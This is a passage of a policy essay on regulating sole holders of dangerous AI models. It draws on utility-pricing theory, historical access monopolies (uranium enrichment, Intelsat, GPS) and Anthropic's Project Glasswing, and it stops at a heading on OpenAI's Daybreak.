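revenue = operating cost + depreciation + return × (plant − accumulated depreciation)

"Plant" is what the company originally paid for its long-lived equipment. Depreciation is the part of that price customers pay back each year, and the return is the percentage investors earn on the part not yet paid back.

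In a 1923 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis proposed basing rates on the original cost of a company's equipment. Until then, regulators had tried to estimate the equipment's current value, and some companies traded assets back and forth at inflated prices to raise the estimate. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Court stopped reviewing which formula regulators used. Rates are constitutional if they let the company operate successfully, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risk, even if a different formula would have given the investors more.

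Suppose a sole holder spends $2 billion a year on running costs and has just finished a model that cost $10 billion. The regulator allows an 8% return. If the regulator assumes the model will last five years, first-year depreciation is $2 billion and the return is $0.8 billion, so the company may collect $4.8 billion. If the regulator assumes one year instead, depreciation is the full $10 billion and the company may collect $12.8 billion.

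The choice of lifetime can change the bill nearly threefold, and the regulator would have little to guide that choice. A gas pipeline lasts for decades, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within a year, though customers can still use it for simpler work.

The five-year lifetime gives early customers a low price at the expense of later ones. If the holder has to build a new $10 billion model every year to stay ahead, then by the fifth year customers are paying off five models at once, at $2 billion a year each, plus an 8% return on the $30 billion still outstanding. With running costs, they pay $14.4 billion a year, more than the $12.8 billion they would pay if each model were written off within a year.

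It also leaves costs unrecovered if the monopoly ends early. After one year, $8 billion of the first model's cost is still unpaid. If an open-weight model of the same quality then appears and customers leave, nobody is left to pay the rest. Joskow describes how American telephone and electricity companies faced competition while they were still paying for mechanical switches and expensive nuclear power stations. Regulators had approved that spending, so the companies expected to recover it, and the argument over these "stranded costs" complicated the change to competition. Investors in an AI holder would know this history and press for a short lifetime or a law that kept customers from leaving.

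Dividing the bill is no easier, because no accounting rule determines how much of the shared training run belongs to Mythos and how much to Fable. In the five-year example, customers owe $2.8 billion in the first year for the model itself. If vetted customers account for 5% of use, a regulator could charge them $140 million. It could also argue that the dangerous capability is the reason for the monopoly and charge them most of the $2.8 billion. Telephone regulators faced the same problem because local and long-distance calls used the same wires. According to Joskow, they could use arbitrary allocations to justify almost any prices they wanted for political reasons, and they generally kept local calls cheap and long-distance calls expensive. An American regulator could similarly set prices that favor American hospitals at the expense of foreign banks, with accounts that appear sound.

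Another difficulty is that prices usually stay fixed until somebody asks for a new review, which may be years away. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model at the start of 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A price approved that January would have been far too high by the autumn. A better rule for AI might tie the holder's price to what competitors charge for similar unrestricted models, much as Judge Mehta tied Google's terms for rivals to those it gives its other customers.

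### Profit from building more

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out a flaw in this kind of price control. The company earns a return on its plant but only recovers what it spends on wages. If the allowed return is higher than the company's cost of raising money, every extra dollar of plant is profitable, so the company will use more plant and fewer workers than the cheapest mix would require. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect.

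If investors would accept 6% and the regulator allows 8%, the holder earns $200 million more than investors require in the first year of a $10 billion model, and $400 million more with a $20 billion model. Paying people to check applicants' identities or watch for misuse is an operating cost, on which the holder earns no return. The formula would therefore reward the holder for training a bigger and perhaps more dangerous model, and give it no similar reason to hire people to guard the one it has, even if the government created the monopoly to reduce danger.

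Lowering the allowed return may not help much, because in the standard version of the theory the distortion gets worse as the allowed return falls towards the true cost of capital. The regulator could instead treat training as a yearly expense that earns no return, which would remove the incentive but make customers pay the whole cost at once. It could also require the safety authority to approve any new training run before its cost counted towards prices.

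Joskow reports that attempts to detect the Averch–Johnson effect in real companies have not been particularly successful. The theory assumes that the regulator knows almost nothing about the company's costs, while actual regulators can inspect its books and reject wasteful spending. Long gaps between price reviews also weaken the effect, because the company keeps whatever it saves in the meantime. Researchers have found clearer evidence that managers of protected companies don't try very hard to keep costs down. Overbuilding seems a more serious worry with an AI company than the weak evidence for the effect suggests, because its managers usually want to build larger models anyway.

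### Worse service at the approved price

A company that can't raise its price can still give customers less for the same price. An AI holder could offer a weaker version of the model, slow it down, tighten usage limits or release each new version to some customers months late. Price control makes this more tempting because cutting quality is one of the few ways left to increase profit.

The holder's incentive to provide poor service is strongest when the customer is also a competitor. Suppose a security firm uses the holder's model to scan banks' software, and the holder also sells a scanning service. If the holder could charge the security firm whatever it liked, it would make money from the firm's success. If a regulator sets the access price at cost, the holder makes no profit from selling access to the firm, but it does profit when a dissatisfied bank switches to its own service. Regulating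 price but not quality could therefore lead the holder to treat the security firm worse than before.

Poor quality is also easy to hide in AI. An electricity customer notices a power cut, but a bank that gets a mediocre list of flaws in its software can't easily tell whether the software is sound, the safeguards are too strict for security work, or the holder has given it a weaker model. An outside tester could run the same tasks through several customers' accounts and compare the results. AISI's 70 short cyber tasks would be enough to start with, as long as the holder couldn't recognise them.

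Delay can be as harmful as poor quality. If the general public, including criminals, can expect similar capabilities about six months after a model's release, a three-month wait like the British banks' wait for Mythos uses up half the time a bank has to repair its systems. Such a delay may do more harm than a high price, and it doesn't appear in a rate review. A nondiscrimination rule for AI would need to set deadlines as well as prices, for example by requiring the holder to admit every qualified applicant within the same number of days.

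### How many dangerous applicants it takes

Whether a duty to serve does more good than harm depends on the eligibility test. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply to use a dangerous model. Each would gain $1 million from it, after paying for access. Serious misuse would cost the public $10 billion. Careful organisations make up 990 of the applicants, and each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing such misuse, perhaps because somebody steals their password. The other ten are malicious or reckless, and each have a 1-in-100 chance.

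The expected harm from serving a careful applicant is $100,000, and from serving a dangerous one it is $100 million. Across all 1,000 applicants, expected harm totals about $1.1 billion, or $1.1 million each. That exceeds the $1 million each would gain, so a regulator who can't tell which applicants are dangerous should refuse them all, even though the 990 careful ones are well worth serving.

If the regulator can identify the ten and turn them away, the answer reverses. The remaining 990 gain $990 million in total and bring $99 million of expected harm, so the net benefit is $891 million. The chance that anyone causes a disaster falls from about 10% to about 1%.

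The check doesn't have to be very good. Each dangerous applicant does $99 million of net expected harm, so serving the group breaks even when nine of the ten remain. A check that caught two would make it worth serving everyone else. One that caught five could wrongly reject up to 44% of the careful applicants before the programme became worse than refusing everyone. Those rejections would be bad for the applicants, which is a good reason to let them appeal.

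These results depend heavily on the size of the disaster. If it would do $100 billion in harm, serving a careful applicant creates $1 million in expected harm, which equals the applicant's gain, so even a perfect check only breaks even. At $1 trillion, the holder should refuse everyone unless it can make the service safer. For a capability that could help somebody start a pandemic, what the holder provides may matter more than whom it serves. For instance, it might return only a finished vaccine design and never let customers ask their own questions.

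The arithmetic is also right only if the ten apply once and accept the answer. A determined attacker will apply again under another name or break into a careful customer's account, so a given check is less effective the more valuable the model is. But refusing a bank does harm too if criminals are about to get a similar tool, so the $1 million that a customer gains should include the losses it avoids from break-ins.

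The holder's interests don't match these totals. If the regulated price just covers the cost of service, the holder gains nothing from one more careful customer. If it would also have to pay for any disaster, that customer costs it $100,000 in expected liability, and it will look for reasons to refuse service. If it never has to pay for disasters, it has little reason to look for the ten dangerous customers. One solution would be to add $100,000 to each customer's bill and put the money into an insurance fund, but then the customers with the smallest budgets, such as university researchers, would need a subsidy.

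### What happened in electricity and telephones

In a 1962 study of the effects of price control, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared average electricity rates in American states with and without a regulatory commission, in several years between 1912 and 1937. They could do this because states had set up commissions at different times. After allowing for differences in factors including fuel costs, income and the use of water power, they found no significant effect of regulation on rates.

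The result is weaker evidence against regulation than it sounds. Many cities in the states without commissions already controlled rates through the franchises they granted, so Stigler and Friedland were partly comparing one kind of regulation with another. States also didn't create commissions at random. In 1978, Gregg Jarrell found that the states that regulated first had started with lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation. He argued that the companies wanted state commissions to protect them from competition and from stricter city governments.

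If a regulator allowed exactly the return that investors need, a company's market value would equal the value of its plant in the regulator's books. Joskow reports that American electricity companies have usually been worth more than that, so investors usually expected to earn more than the minimum. Some of the excess arises because an efficient company can keep what it saves between reviews. Price control evidently didn't ruin these companies, and a company under an access duty might also stay profitable under it.

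The evidence on forced sharing is more encouraging for people who want access. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties. In a 2020 paper, Martin Watzinger and three colleagues compared how often other companies' later inventions built on these patents with how often they built on similar patents that the settlement didn't cover. Innovation based on Bell's patents rose and stayed higher for years, but all of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the market for telecommunications equipment, and free licensing made no measurable difference to innovation in that industry.

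A security firm that depends on an AI holder might be in the same position as Bell's would-be competitors, with a right to the technology but no fair chance to sell what it makes. Bell's licensees could at least learn from a patent and keep the knowledge, while a customer with managed access, who sends requests to a model on someone else's computers, learns much less about how to build one. The 1956 settlement is therefore better evidence about releasing weights than about managed access.

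Telephone unbundling is closer to managed access. From the late 1990s, many governments made established telephone companies lease their local lines to competitors at regulated prices. In a 2012 study of more than 70 operators in 20 European countries over ten years, Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller found that stricter access rules reduced investment by the established companies and by individual entrants, apparently because companies had less reason to build lines they would have to share or could rent instead. In Britain, Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found in 2015 that competitors using leased lines increased the number of people with broadband only in the early years, but continued to improve service quality after that.

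Telecoms economists usually see the fall in entrants' investment as a drawback, because they want competitors to build their own networks. But less investment would be a benefit where a capability becomes more dangerous with each extra holder. A company that can rent a dangerous model cheaply and reliably has less reason to train one, so fair access might help keep the number of holders down. This is the most useful point in the economic evidence for a defender of exclusive control, though the evidence is about companies that wanted to make money and could take a dispute to a regulator or a court in their own country.

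None of these researchers measured how governments respond to access duties. A telephone company rents a line if renting is cheaper than laying its own, but a defence ministry might build its own model even if renting were cheaper, because renting would make it dependent on another country.

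## Historical evidence: American monopolies that promised access to other states

At least three times, the United States has controlled a technology that other governments wanted and has offered them access to it: enriched uranium for power stations, communications satellites, and the GPS navigation system. Each time, some of those governments eventually built their own. Their reasons are evidence about whether states will keep relying on another country's technology when they can build their own.

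Uranium enrichment is the closest parallel to a dangerous AI model. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 2 to 3%, and a weapon needs more than 90%. A country with its own enrichment plant can produce uranium for either use, while a country that buys finished fuel gets only what it needs for electricity. Selling fuel from American plants was therefore much like giving managed access to a model, because customers got reactor fuel without the means to enrich uranium themselves.

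### What Washington promised

The US government built its first uranium enrichment plant during the Second World War to make bombs. By the 1970s it had three plants under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and they mostly served power stations. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange 1986) describes how Congress regulated this monopoly. Montange was a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, and he wrote while uranium producers were fighting the government in court over enrichment.

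In 1964 Congress added section 161(v) to the Atomic Energy Act, which let the AEC enrich customers' uranium for a fee. The section resembled ordinary utility regulation. Prices for American customers had to be nondiscriminatory, and foreigners couldn't pay less than Americans. The AEC also had to write down its terms and give a congressional committee 45 days to review them.

Congress took the price rule seriously. In 1969 President Nixon asked the AEC to run its plants more like a business, and the agency proposed a price that included the profit a private company would want. Congress's auditors advised that the law didn't allow a profit, and Congress then rewrote the section to require prices based on "recovery of the Government's costs over a reasonable period of time". The committee also decided that the defence budget would pay much of the cost of unused capacity until customers were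 using three-quarters of the plants.

Before any sale, a foreign customer's government had to sign an Agreement for Cooperation with the United States, which promised "equitable access" to American enrichment. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in 1975 that American officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served, for foreigners and Americans alike. The AEC's policy was also to supply a foreign power station for its whole economic life, on essentially the same terms that American customers got.

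In return, the United States got influence over other countries' nuclear programmes. The State Department's secret *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from late 1974, explained that a country that needed American fuel every year or so had a strong reason to keep its promises not to make weapons. Washington could demand inspections and other safeguards even when the reactor came from another country. American officials therefore saw reliable supply as part of the effort to limit the number of countries with the bomb. A defender of exclusive control over AI would hope for a similar benefit from an access duty.

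### The shortage of June 1974

Until 1973 a utility could sign a contract about a year before it needed fuel, and under the usual contract it owed nothing if its reactor was late. The AEC expected demand to outgrow its three plants and wanted private companies to build the next ones. To get firmer orders, it required new customers to sign eight years ahead for at least ten years' supply. Utilities that needed their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

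In March 1974 the AEC's Brussels office reported that Europeans weren't much interested. At the end of May it expected them to order fuel for only seven reactors. By the deadline a month later, Western Europe had sent in 33 requests.

GAO couldn't fully explain the rush but offered some plausible reasons. The oil crisis had led several countries to speed up their nuclear programmes. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium, had fallen about two years behind schedule, and buyers weren't sure that the French-led consortium Eurodif would start on time. Montange adds that the new contract itself caused panic buying. Fuel is cheap compared with a reactor, but the reactor is useless without it, so utilities ordered enough for every reactor they might conceivably build.

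The orders and requests, measured by the size of the power stations they would fuel, came to far more than the AEC could supply:

| Megawatts, 30 June 1974 | American | Foreign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts already signed | 205,000 | 68,000 | 273,000 |
| Requests pending | 16,000 | 75,000 | 91,000 |
| Total | 221,000 | 143,000 | 364,000 |

The three plants could fuel about 290,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, or 320,000 if the AEC changed how it ran them and used more natural uranium. The AEC's rules didn't allow it to contract for more than it could supply, so it stopped signing contracts in June.

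There were 93 requests waiting, and on a strict first-come basis the first 46 would have received ordinary contracts. Japan, which had applied early, would have received 25 of the 27 it wanted, Western Europe one of 33, and American applicants 14 of 15.

Senior officials met and recommended keeping to the queue. After more talks with the State Department, the AEC decided that the result was unfair to Europe and took six contracts from Japan's share. Two went to France, two to West Germany and one to Spain. The sixth went to a utility in Puerto Rico, the one American applicant that the queue would have left out. Mexico and Yugoslavia got preference because of earlier commitments through the International Atomic Energy Agency. By October all 15 American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones had ordinary contracts. The other 45 foreign customers got an offer that would take effect only if American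 regulators approved the reuse of plutonium from spent fuel.

In late June, the AEC signed provisional contracts for four reactors with Egypt, Israel and Iran, ahead of American utilities that were still waiting. Nixon had promised the three countries contracts as part of his Middle East diplomacy.

The AEC probably did not drop nondiscrimination to favor Americans, because American utilities had mostly applied early and gained only one contract from the change. A bigger problem was that people could reasonably disagree about what "equitable access" meant in a shortage. If the AEC had divided its 48 contracts in proportion to requests, American utilities would have received about 8 of the 15 they requested, Western Europe 17 of 33 and Japan 14 of 27. That would also have been equitable, but much worse for Americans. The officials who chose between the methods all worked for the American government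 and already knew who would gain from each.

An AI company could face the same choice if it ran short of chips. A duty to serve would need to specify in advance whether the company must ration by date of application, in equal shares or by urgency, and whether customers in its own country get any preference.

On 6 August, three days before he left office, Nixon announced that the United States would in any event meet the needs of the 45 customers with conditional offers, and American embassies repeated the promise. The promise depended on enrichment capacity that didn't exist yet. GAO found that no private company had firmly committed to building a plant, and that the government's stockpile could fill the gap only temporarily. The State Department study observed that foreign customers would clearly rather have a contract than an assurance, and judged that they cared more about reliability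 than about price or contract terms.

### Did the closed order book create the rivals?

Montange claims that the government forced other countries to build competing plants when it stopped taking orders in 1974. One of his sources is a speech by the president of Cogema, a French competitor. The claim is too strong, because the rival projects were already under way. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970. In March 1974, three months before the AEC stopped signing contracts, Europe lacked interest, and the first reason GAO gives is that Eurodif and Urenco were firming up their plans.

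The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the AEC made it easier for Europe's plants to find customers, though it probably didn't cause Europe to build them. The rush in June suggests that European utilities didn't yet trust their own consortia and would have bought American fuel for dozens of reactors. They lost that option when the AEC closed its order book. By the end of the year, the State Department study warned that delay and uncertainty were driving foreign customers to look for other suppliers and to start or expand their own programmes.

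Some of those customers later switched to more expensive suppliers. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), Bill Voigt, who was in charge of uranium at the Department of Energy, told the commissioners that contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish reactor, worth about $1 billion, had been cancelled. The German utilities had moved to Urenco and the Spanish one to Eurodif. American enrichment cost $88.65 per unit, which Voigt thought was $20 to $30 less than Urenco and Eurodif charged. He said one of the utilities' main worries was whether they could get the fuel out of the United States, but he accepted that the German government had also pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco.

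The worry about exports was reasonable, because one American agency sold the enrichment and another had to license each export. A customer could have a valid contract and still not get its fuel. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which tightened the conditions for existing customer countries and required the government to renegotiate its agreements with them. Soon afterwards, some fuel was delayed for three or four months. Voigt wanted five-year export licences to match his five-year contracts.

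Congress had good reason to pass the 1978 law, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Safety rules for a dangerous technology have to change when new dangers appear. But customers also learn from each change that the seller's government can alter the terms after they've come to rely on them. An AI regulator would have the same problem, which it could reduce by giving existing customers notice and a transition period except in emergencies, although the worst dangers may well be emergencies.

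Most customers stayed. Voigt reported that about 98% of those with the rigid 1973 contract wanted to convert to a new, more flexible American one. Leaving meant losing money, including an advance payment of about $4 million for a large reactor, so some may have stayed reluctantly. Still, the mass departure that American officials had feared in 1974 had not happened by 1979.

The shortage of enrichment capacity did not last. Utilities cancelled or delayed reactors across the world, and nobody ordered a new one in the United States after 1978. Voigt agreed, when a commissioner asked, that it had been clear customers couldn't use fuel as fast as they had ordered it. According to Montange, non-communist countries had access to 41.5 million units of enrichment capacity in 1985 and needed about 22 million. Most of the surplus was American. The AEC had turned customers away because of demand that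 its own contract had helped to create.

The price rule then made the position worse. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the plants, was supposed to recover its costs from its customers. As customers left, the cost rose for each one that remained, giving it a reason to leave too. The department tried to write off about $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment to compete, but Congress's auditors said this was illegal. Stranded costs can evidently be as serious a problem for a public monopoly as for a private one.

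The new plants also led to the proliferation that American officials had hoped to prevent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s, took designs for its enrichment machines home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco's owners were friendly democracies with a lawful use for the technology, so even a responsible second holder can make a dangerous technology more likely to spread.

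### Intelsat and a share in decisions

Satellite customers were offered a vote, which uranium customers never had. In the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, Congress authorised a global system that would provide nondiscriminatory service to all nations (Rein and Frank, 1989, *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*). The system belonged to Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States founded with its allies in 1964. Comsat, a private American company created by Congress for the purpose, managed it.

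The United States could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes the decision to share it largely to the Cold War, because Washington wanted to win over poorer countries and imposing a system on them would have made a bad impression. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised they didn't have the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

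Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. New members' votes were capped so that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, 8.5% was enough if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so with their support the United States could pass those decisions after 60 days even if all the European members opposed them.

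Besides service, members got free use of Intelsat's inventions and technical data and a return on the money they invested. The United States also committed to renegotiate the whole arrangement within a few years, and it did. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and gave every country one vote in a new assembly. Under them, Comsat also began to hand over management. By the late 1980s Intelsat had 114 members, while the rival network that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 stayed small.

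This is the most encouraging record of the three. A dominant state gave its customers some power at first and more later, as it had promised, and most of the world joined. It helped that a communications satellite isn't very dangerous. The rockets were dangerous, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and the United States didn't share control of them.

### The satellite that couldn't do business

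In November 1968, American officials were preparing to negotiate Intelsat's permanent rules. France and other European countries wanted the right to run their own regional satellite systems. *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management, described launches as "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. It recommended that the United States refuse to launch any communications satellite, even a domestic one for Canada, that didn't fit Intelsat's objectives.

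The office argued that countries making many long-distance calls would design satellites for themselves, and that smaller countries would get service only when it suited the larger ones. Keeping everybody in one system would protect the customers who were least profitable to serve, an argument that utility regulators would recognise. But the office also wanted to limit French influence in Africa and Soviet influence in Asia. O'Malley (1968), in a staff memorandum also titled *INTELSAT Conference*, warned that if the United States launched a satellite for Canada and refused to launch one for Europe, the Europeans would call it discrimination.

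France and West Germany had already agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, which could each carry two television channels or several hundred telephone calls. They told Washington that the project was experimental, but American suspicions were justified. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reported that the two countries had unofficially revealed a plan to make Symphonie the first stage of a working system that might serve French-speaking Africa.

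The two governments also wanted more from Intelsat itself. They hoped that proven skill in building satellites would win their companies more of its contracts. The CIA saw signs that this was working, because the share of work going to firms outside the United States had risen from zero for Intelsat's first generation of satellites to at least 28% for the fourth. A member with some ability to leave could apparently bargain for better treatment than its votes alone would have brought.

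In October 1970 the State Department offered European governments launches on generous terms if they contributed substantially to the next American space programme. The United States would launch their satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. Comsat objected. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, who had made the offer, told Comsat's president that the terms would change. The United States would now promise a launch only if two-thirds of the members voted in favour, Johnson explained in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*. Intelsat then had 77 members, so Europe would have needed 52 votes. If a two-thirds vote had been needed to block a launch, 26 supporters would have been enough to save it. Johnson saw only the "remotest possibility" that a proposal would pass if the United States said it would significantly harm Intelsat.

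Johnson mentioned in a covering note that he had used wording Comsat sent to his office the day before. Comsat, which managed the monopoly, had therefore helped write the conditions on which its customers could launch a competitor. An AI developer would have the same interest in the eligibility test for a restricted model, which is a good reason not to let it draft the test.

Europe's rocket, Europa II, failed in 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany had no good alternative to an American launch for their two Symphonie satellites. NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975 on the condition that their owners use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. The satellites worked, but they couldn't compete with Intelsat.

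On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved a new rocket, later called Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, published by the rocket's maker, ArianeGroup, traces the programme to the American refusal to launch the Symphonie satellite without a "draconian non-compete clause". The company has an interest in a stirring story about its origins, and its account leaves out other motives. European governments had been trying to build a joint rocket since the early 1960s, before Symphonie existed. France also wanted military independence from the United States and had left NATO's military command in 1966.

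The American terms weakened the case against Ariane. British ministers had argued for years that Europe should buy American launches because they would be cheaper and better. They were probably right about the rockets, but their argument was much less persuasive once the seller could decide what the satellite was allowed to do. In 1977 the new rocket won an order from Intelsat itself, one of the people involved recalled in Via Satellite.

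The United States also stopped protecting Intelsat's monopoly. For some twenty years its regulators had directed traffic to Intelsat, for instance by making AT&T open one satellite circuit for each undersea cable circuit it wanted to use. In the 1980s, according to Rein and Frank, the government dropped these protections and let private companies lay cables and launch satellites. Smaller countries that depended on Intelsat had reason to worry, but Forethought notes that competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant it had to lower them in poor countries too. A nondiscrimination rule can therefore protect weak customers even after a monopoly ends, as long as the supplier survives. Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

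### Free to everyone, and still not enough

GPS is a good test of how much price and equal treatment matter to governments. The United States runs the satellites and charges nothing for the signal. Anyone with a receiver can use it without applying, waiting in a queue or proving eligibility.

Free access to GPS nearly kept China from building a competitor. Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski report that early Chinese opponents of BeiDou, China's own navigation system, asked why the country needed it when it could already use GPS for free. Money was also short because human spaceflight had priority. BeiDou's supporters won when the economy improved and the leadership came to believe that China had to end its dependence on foreigners.

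Chinese officers often date this change of mind to 1996, when China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan during a crisis over the island. According to The Diplomat (2020), China lost track of two of the missiles and claims that the United States had cut off the GPS signal. The claim is unproven, but Chan reported in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* that a retired senior official cited the episode as the reason for the new system. Even if the signal never stopped, the Chinese military knew that a rival could stop it and that China might not be able to tell a deliberate cut from a fault. A government using a restricted AI model on someone else's computers would have the same doubt whenever the model slowed down or gave a poor answer.

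An access duty could hardly have resolved China's complaint. China wanted a signal it could rely on while firing missiles to intimidate Taiwan, and no sensible American eligibility test would have guaranteed one for that purpose. Fair terms for other uses won't satisfy a state if the use it cares about most is one the holder exists to prevent.

The European Union is the harder case for defenders of exclusive control, because most of its members were American allies. In 1999 the European Commission asked their governments to support Galileo, a European navigation system. CORDIS's *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission* reports that the Commission complained of dependence on American and Russian satellites "over which Europe has no control". It also had commercial ambitions and wanted Galileo to set the industry standard.

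At the time, the United States was deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in May 2000, which removed the most obvious complaint about quality. But poor service had never been the main objection, and later that year the Commission still called a European constellation of 30 satellites "a prerequisite for the EU's independence" in satellite navigation, according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*.

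### The states that stayed customers

These three cases are well known partly because other countries ended their dependence on the monopolies. A government that bought foreign fuel for forty years without incident gets little attention, so a list of famous monopolies will make dependence look less stable than it is. All three cases are also American, and most of the important decisions fall within about thirty years. The cases are evidence of how access promises fail, but not of how often they do.

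One way to reduce the bias is to count everyone who was in the same position. GAO listed 17 foreign countries with requests for American enrichment in mid-1974:

- Brazil, Britain, France, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and West Germany have all had enrichment plants on their territory, either before or after that date.
- Italy and Spain bought shares in Eurodif.
- Mexico, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia ran reactors for years on fuel enriched abroad.
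- Greece, Portugal and Thailand never built a nuclear power station.

Of the 14 countries that later used nuclear power, eight had enrichment plants and six didn't. Japan was one of the eight, even though it had the best place in the queue. The split is more uneven in the other two cases. Most of Intelsat's members never built a rocket that could launch a satellite, and most countries still have no navigation satellites.

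The states that broke away were mostly rich or technically advanced, and they wanted a foreign policy of their own. Fair access may do little to stop such states, but it may go a long way toward satisfying the others. That would still be worthwhile, because fewer holders would mean less risk. If each holder has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, as in the earlier illustration, the total yearly risk is about 3% with three holders and about 26% with thirty.

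But the contented customers usually had more than one possible supplier. By the 1980s South Korea could buy uranium enrichment from American, French, British-Dutch-German or Soviet suppliers, and a modern phone can use European and Chinese navigation satellites as well as American ones. Countries that built their own systems made it safer for others to depend on foreign suppliers. If the law forbade a second holder of a dangerous AI capability, small states would lose that protection, and it's unclear whether they would be as content to depend on the sole holder.

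The timing also limits how much blame the United States deserves. Urenco came before the closed order book, and Europa came before the restrictions on Symphonie. In both China and Europe, some people wanted independence from the start, while others thought it a waste of money when the Americans offered a good service. American lapses, real or suspected, helped those who wanted independence win. A more reliable supplier might have delayed the rival programmes or kept them smaller, but judging by Galileo, it probably wouldn't have stopped all of them.

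The best counterexample is nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the money and skill to build them and faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, yet both relied on an American promise of protection. Depending on the United States for defense was much more frightening than depending on it for fuel. They accepted this partly because the United States, which had defeated both in war, pressed them hard not to build their own weapons. But it also stationed troops in both countries, and any attack would have put those troops in danger. The United States therefore had something to lose if it broke its promise, whereas it had no such stake when it moved six uranium contracts from Japan to other customers. France had the same promise of protection but doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, so it built its own bomb.

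## Evidence from AI in use: companies choosing who gets access

Banks that wanted Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 had no statute or written agreement to rely on, unlike foreign buyers of American reactor fuel, who had both when supply ran short. No law required Anthropic to serve anyone, so it chose its own users, within whatever limits the US government set. OpenAI soon did much the same with its cyber models. Their choices are the best evidence so far of how AI companies share a dangerous capability when they have no duty to. This evidence covers about eight months of conduct by two companies, and most of it comes from their own announcements and from press reports, some of which cite unnamed sources.

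### The members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

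Early use was mostly free. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so members if split equally. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing and explained its choice more fully. It said that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had places for one in a thousand.

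A good argument for starting with the big software suppliers is that everyone who uses their products gets the repairs. A bank with no access to Mythos Preview still benefits when someone else uses it to fix Linux. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video program that much other software relies on. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

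But Microsoft won't scan a British bank's payment system, which may be decades old and exist nowhere else. The argument also doesn't explain why JPMorgan is on the list, since other banks don't run on JPMorgan's software. An attack on either JPMorgan or HSBC could be catastrophic, and Anthropic didn't explain in either announcement why one large bank qualified before another.

Organisations had no formal way to apply for access, so they lobbied. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by early June they had spent two months pressing Anthropic behind the scenes, and Anthropic still had no date for a proper application process. Lobbying tends to favour organisations that already know someone at the company, which is one reason common carriers have to take customers on published terms.

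Members had only light duties to share what they learned. They were to exchange information and best practices with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Their contracts also contained confidentiality terms. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that Anthropic loosened these terms in May and told members they could generally share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the press or the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure. Anthropic said that members had originally asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that regulators had privately pressed for the change because the programme left out most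 financial supervisors.

The new terms allow members to share findings but don't require it. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in software that its competitors also use, it may warn them or say nothing. A law that required members to pass on such findings would give excluded banks some of the benefit of Mythos without adding users.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

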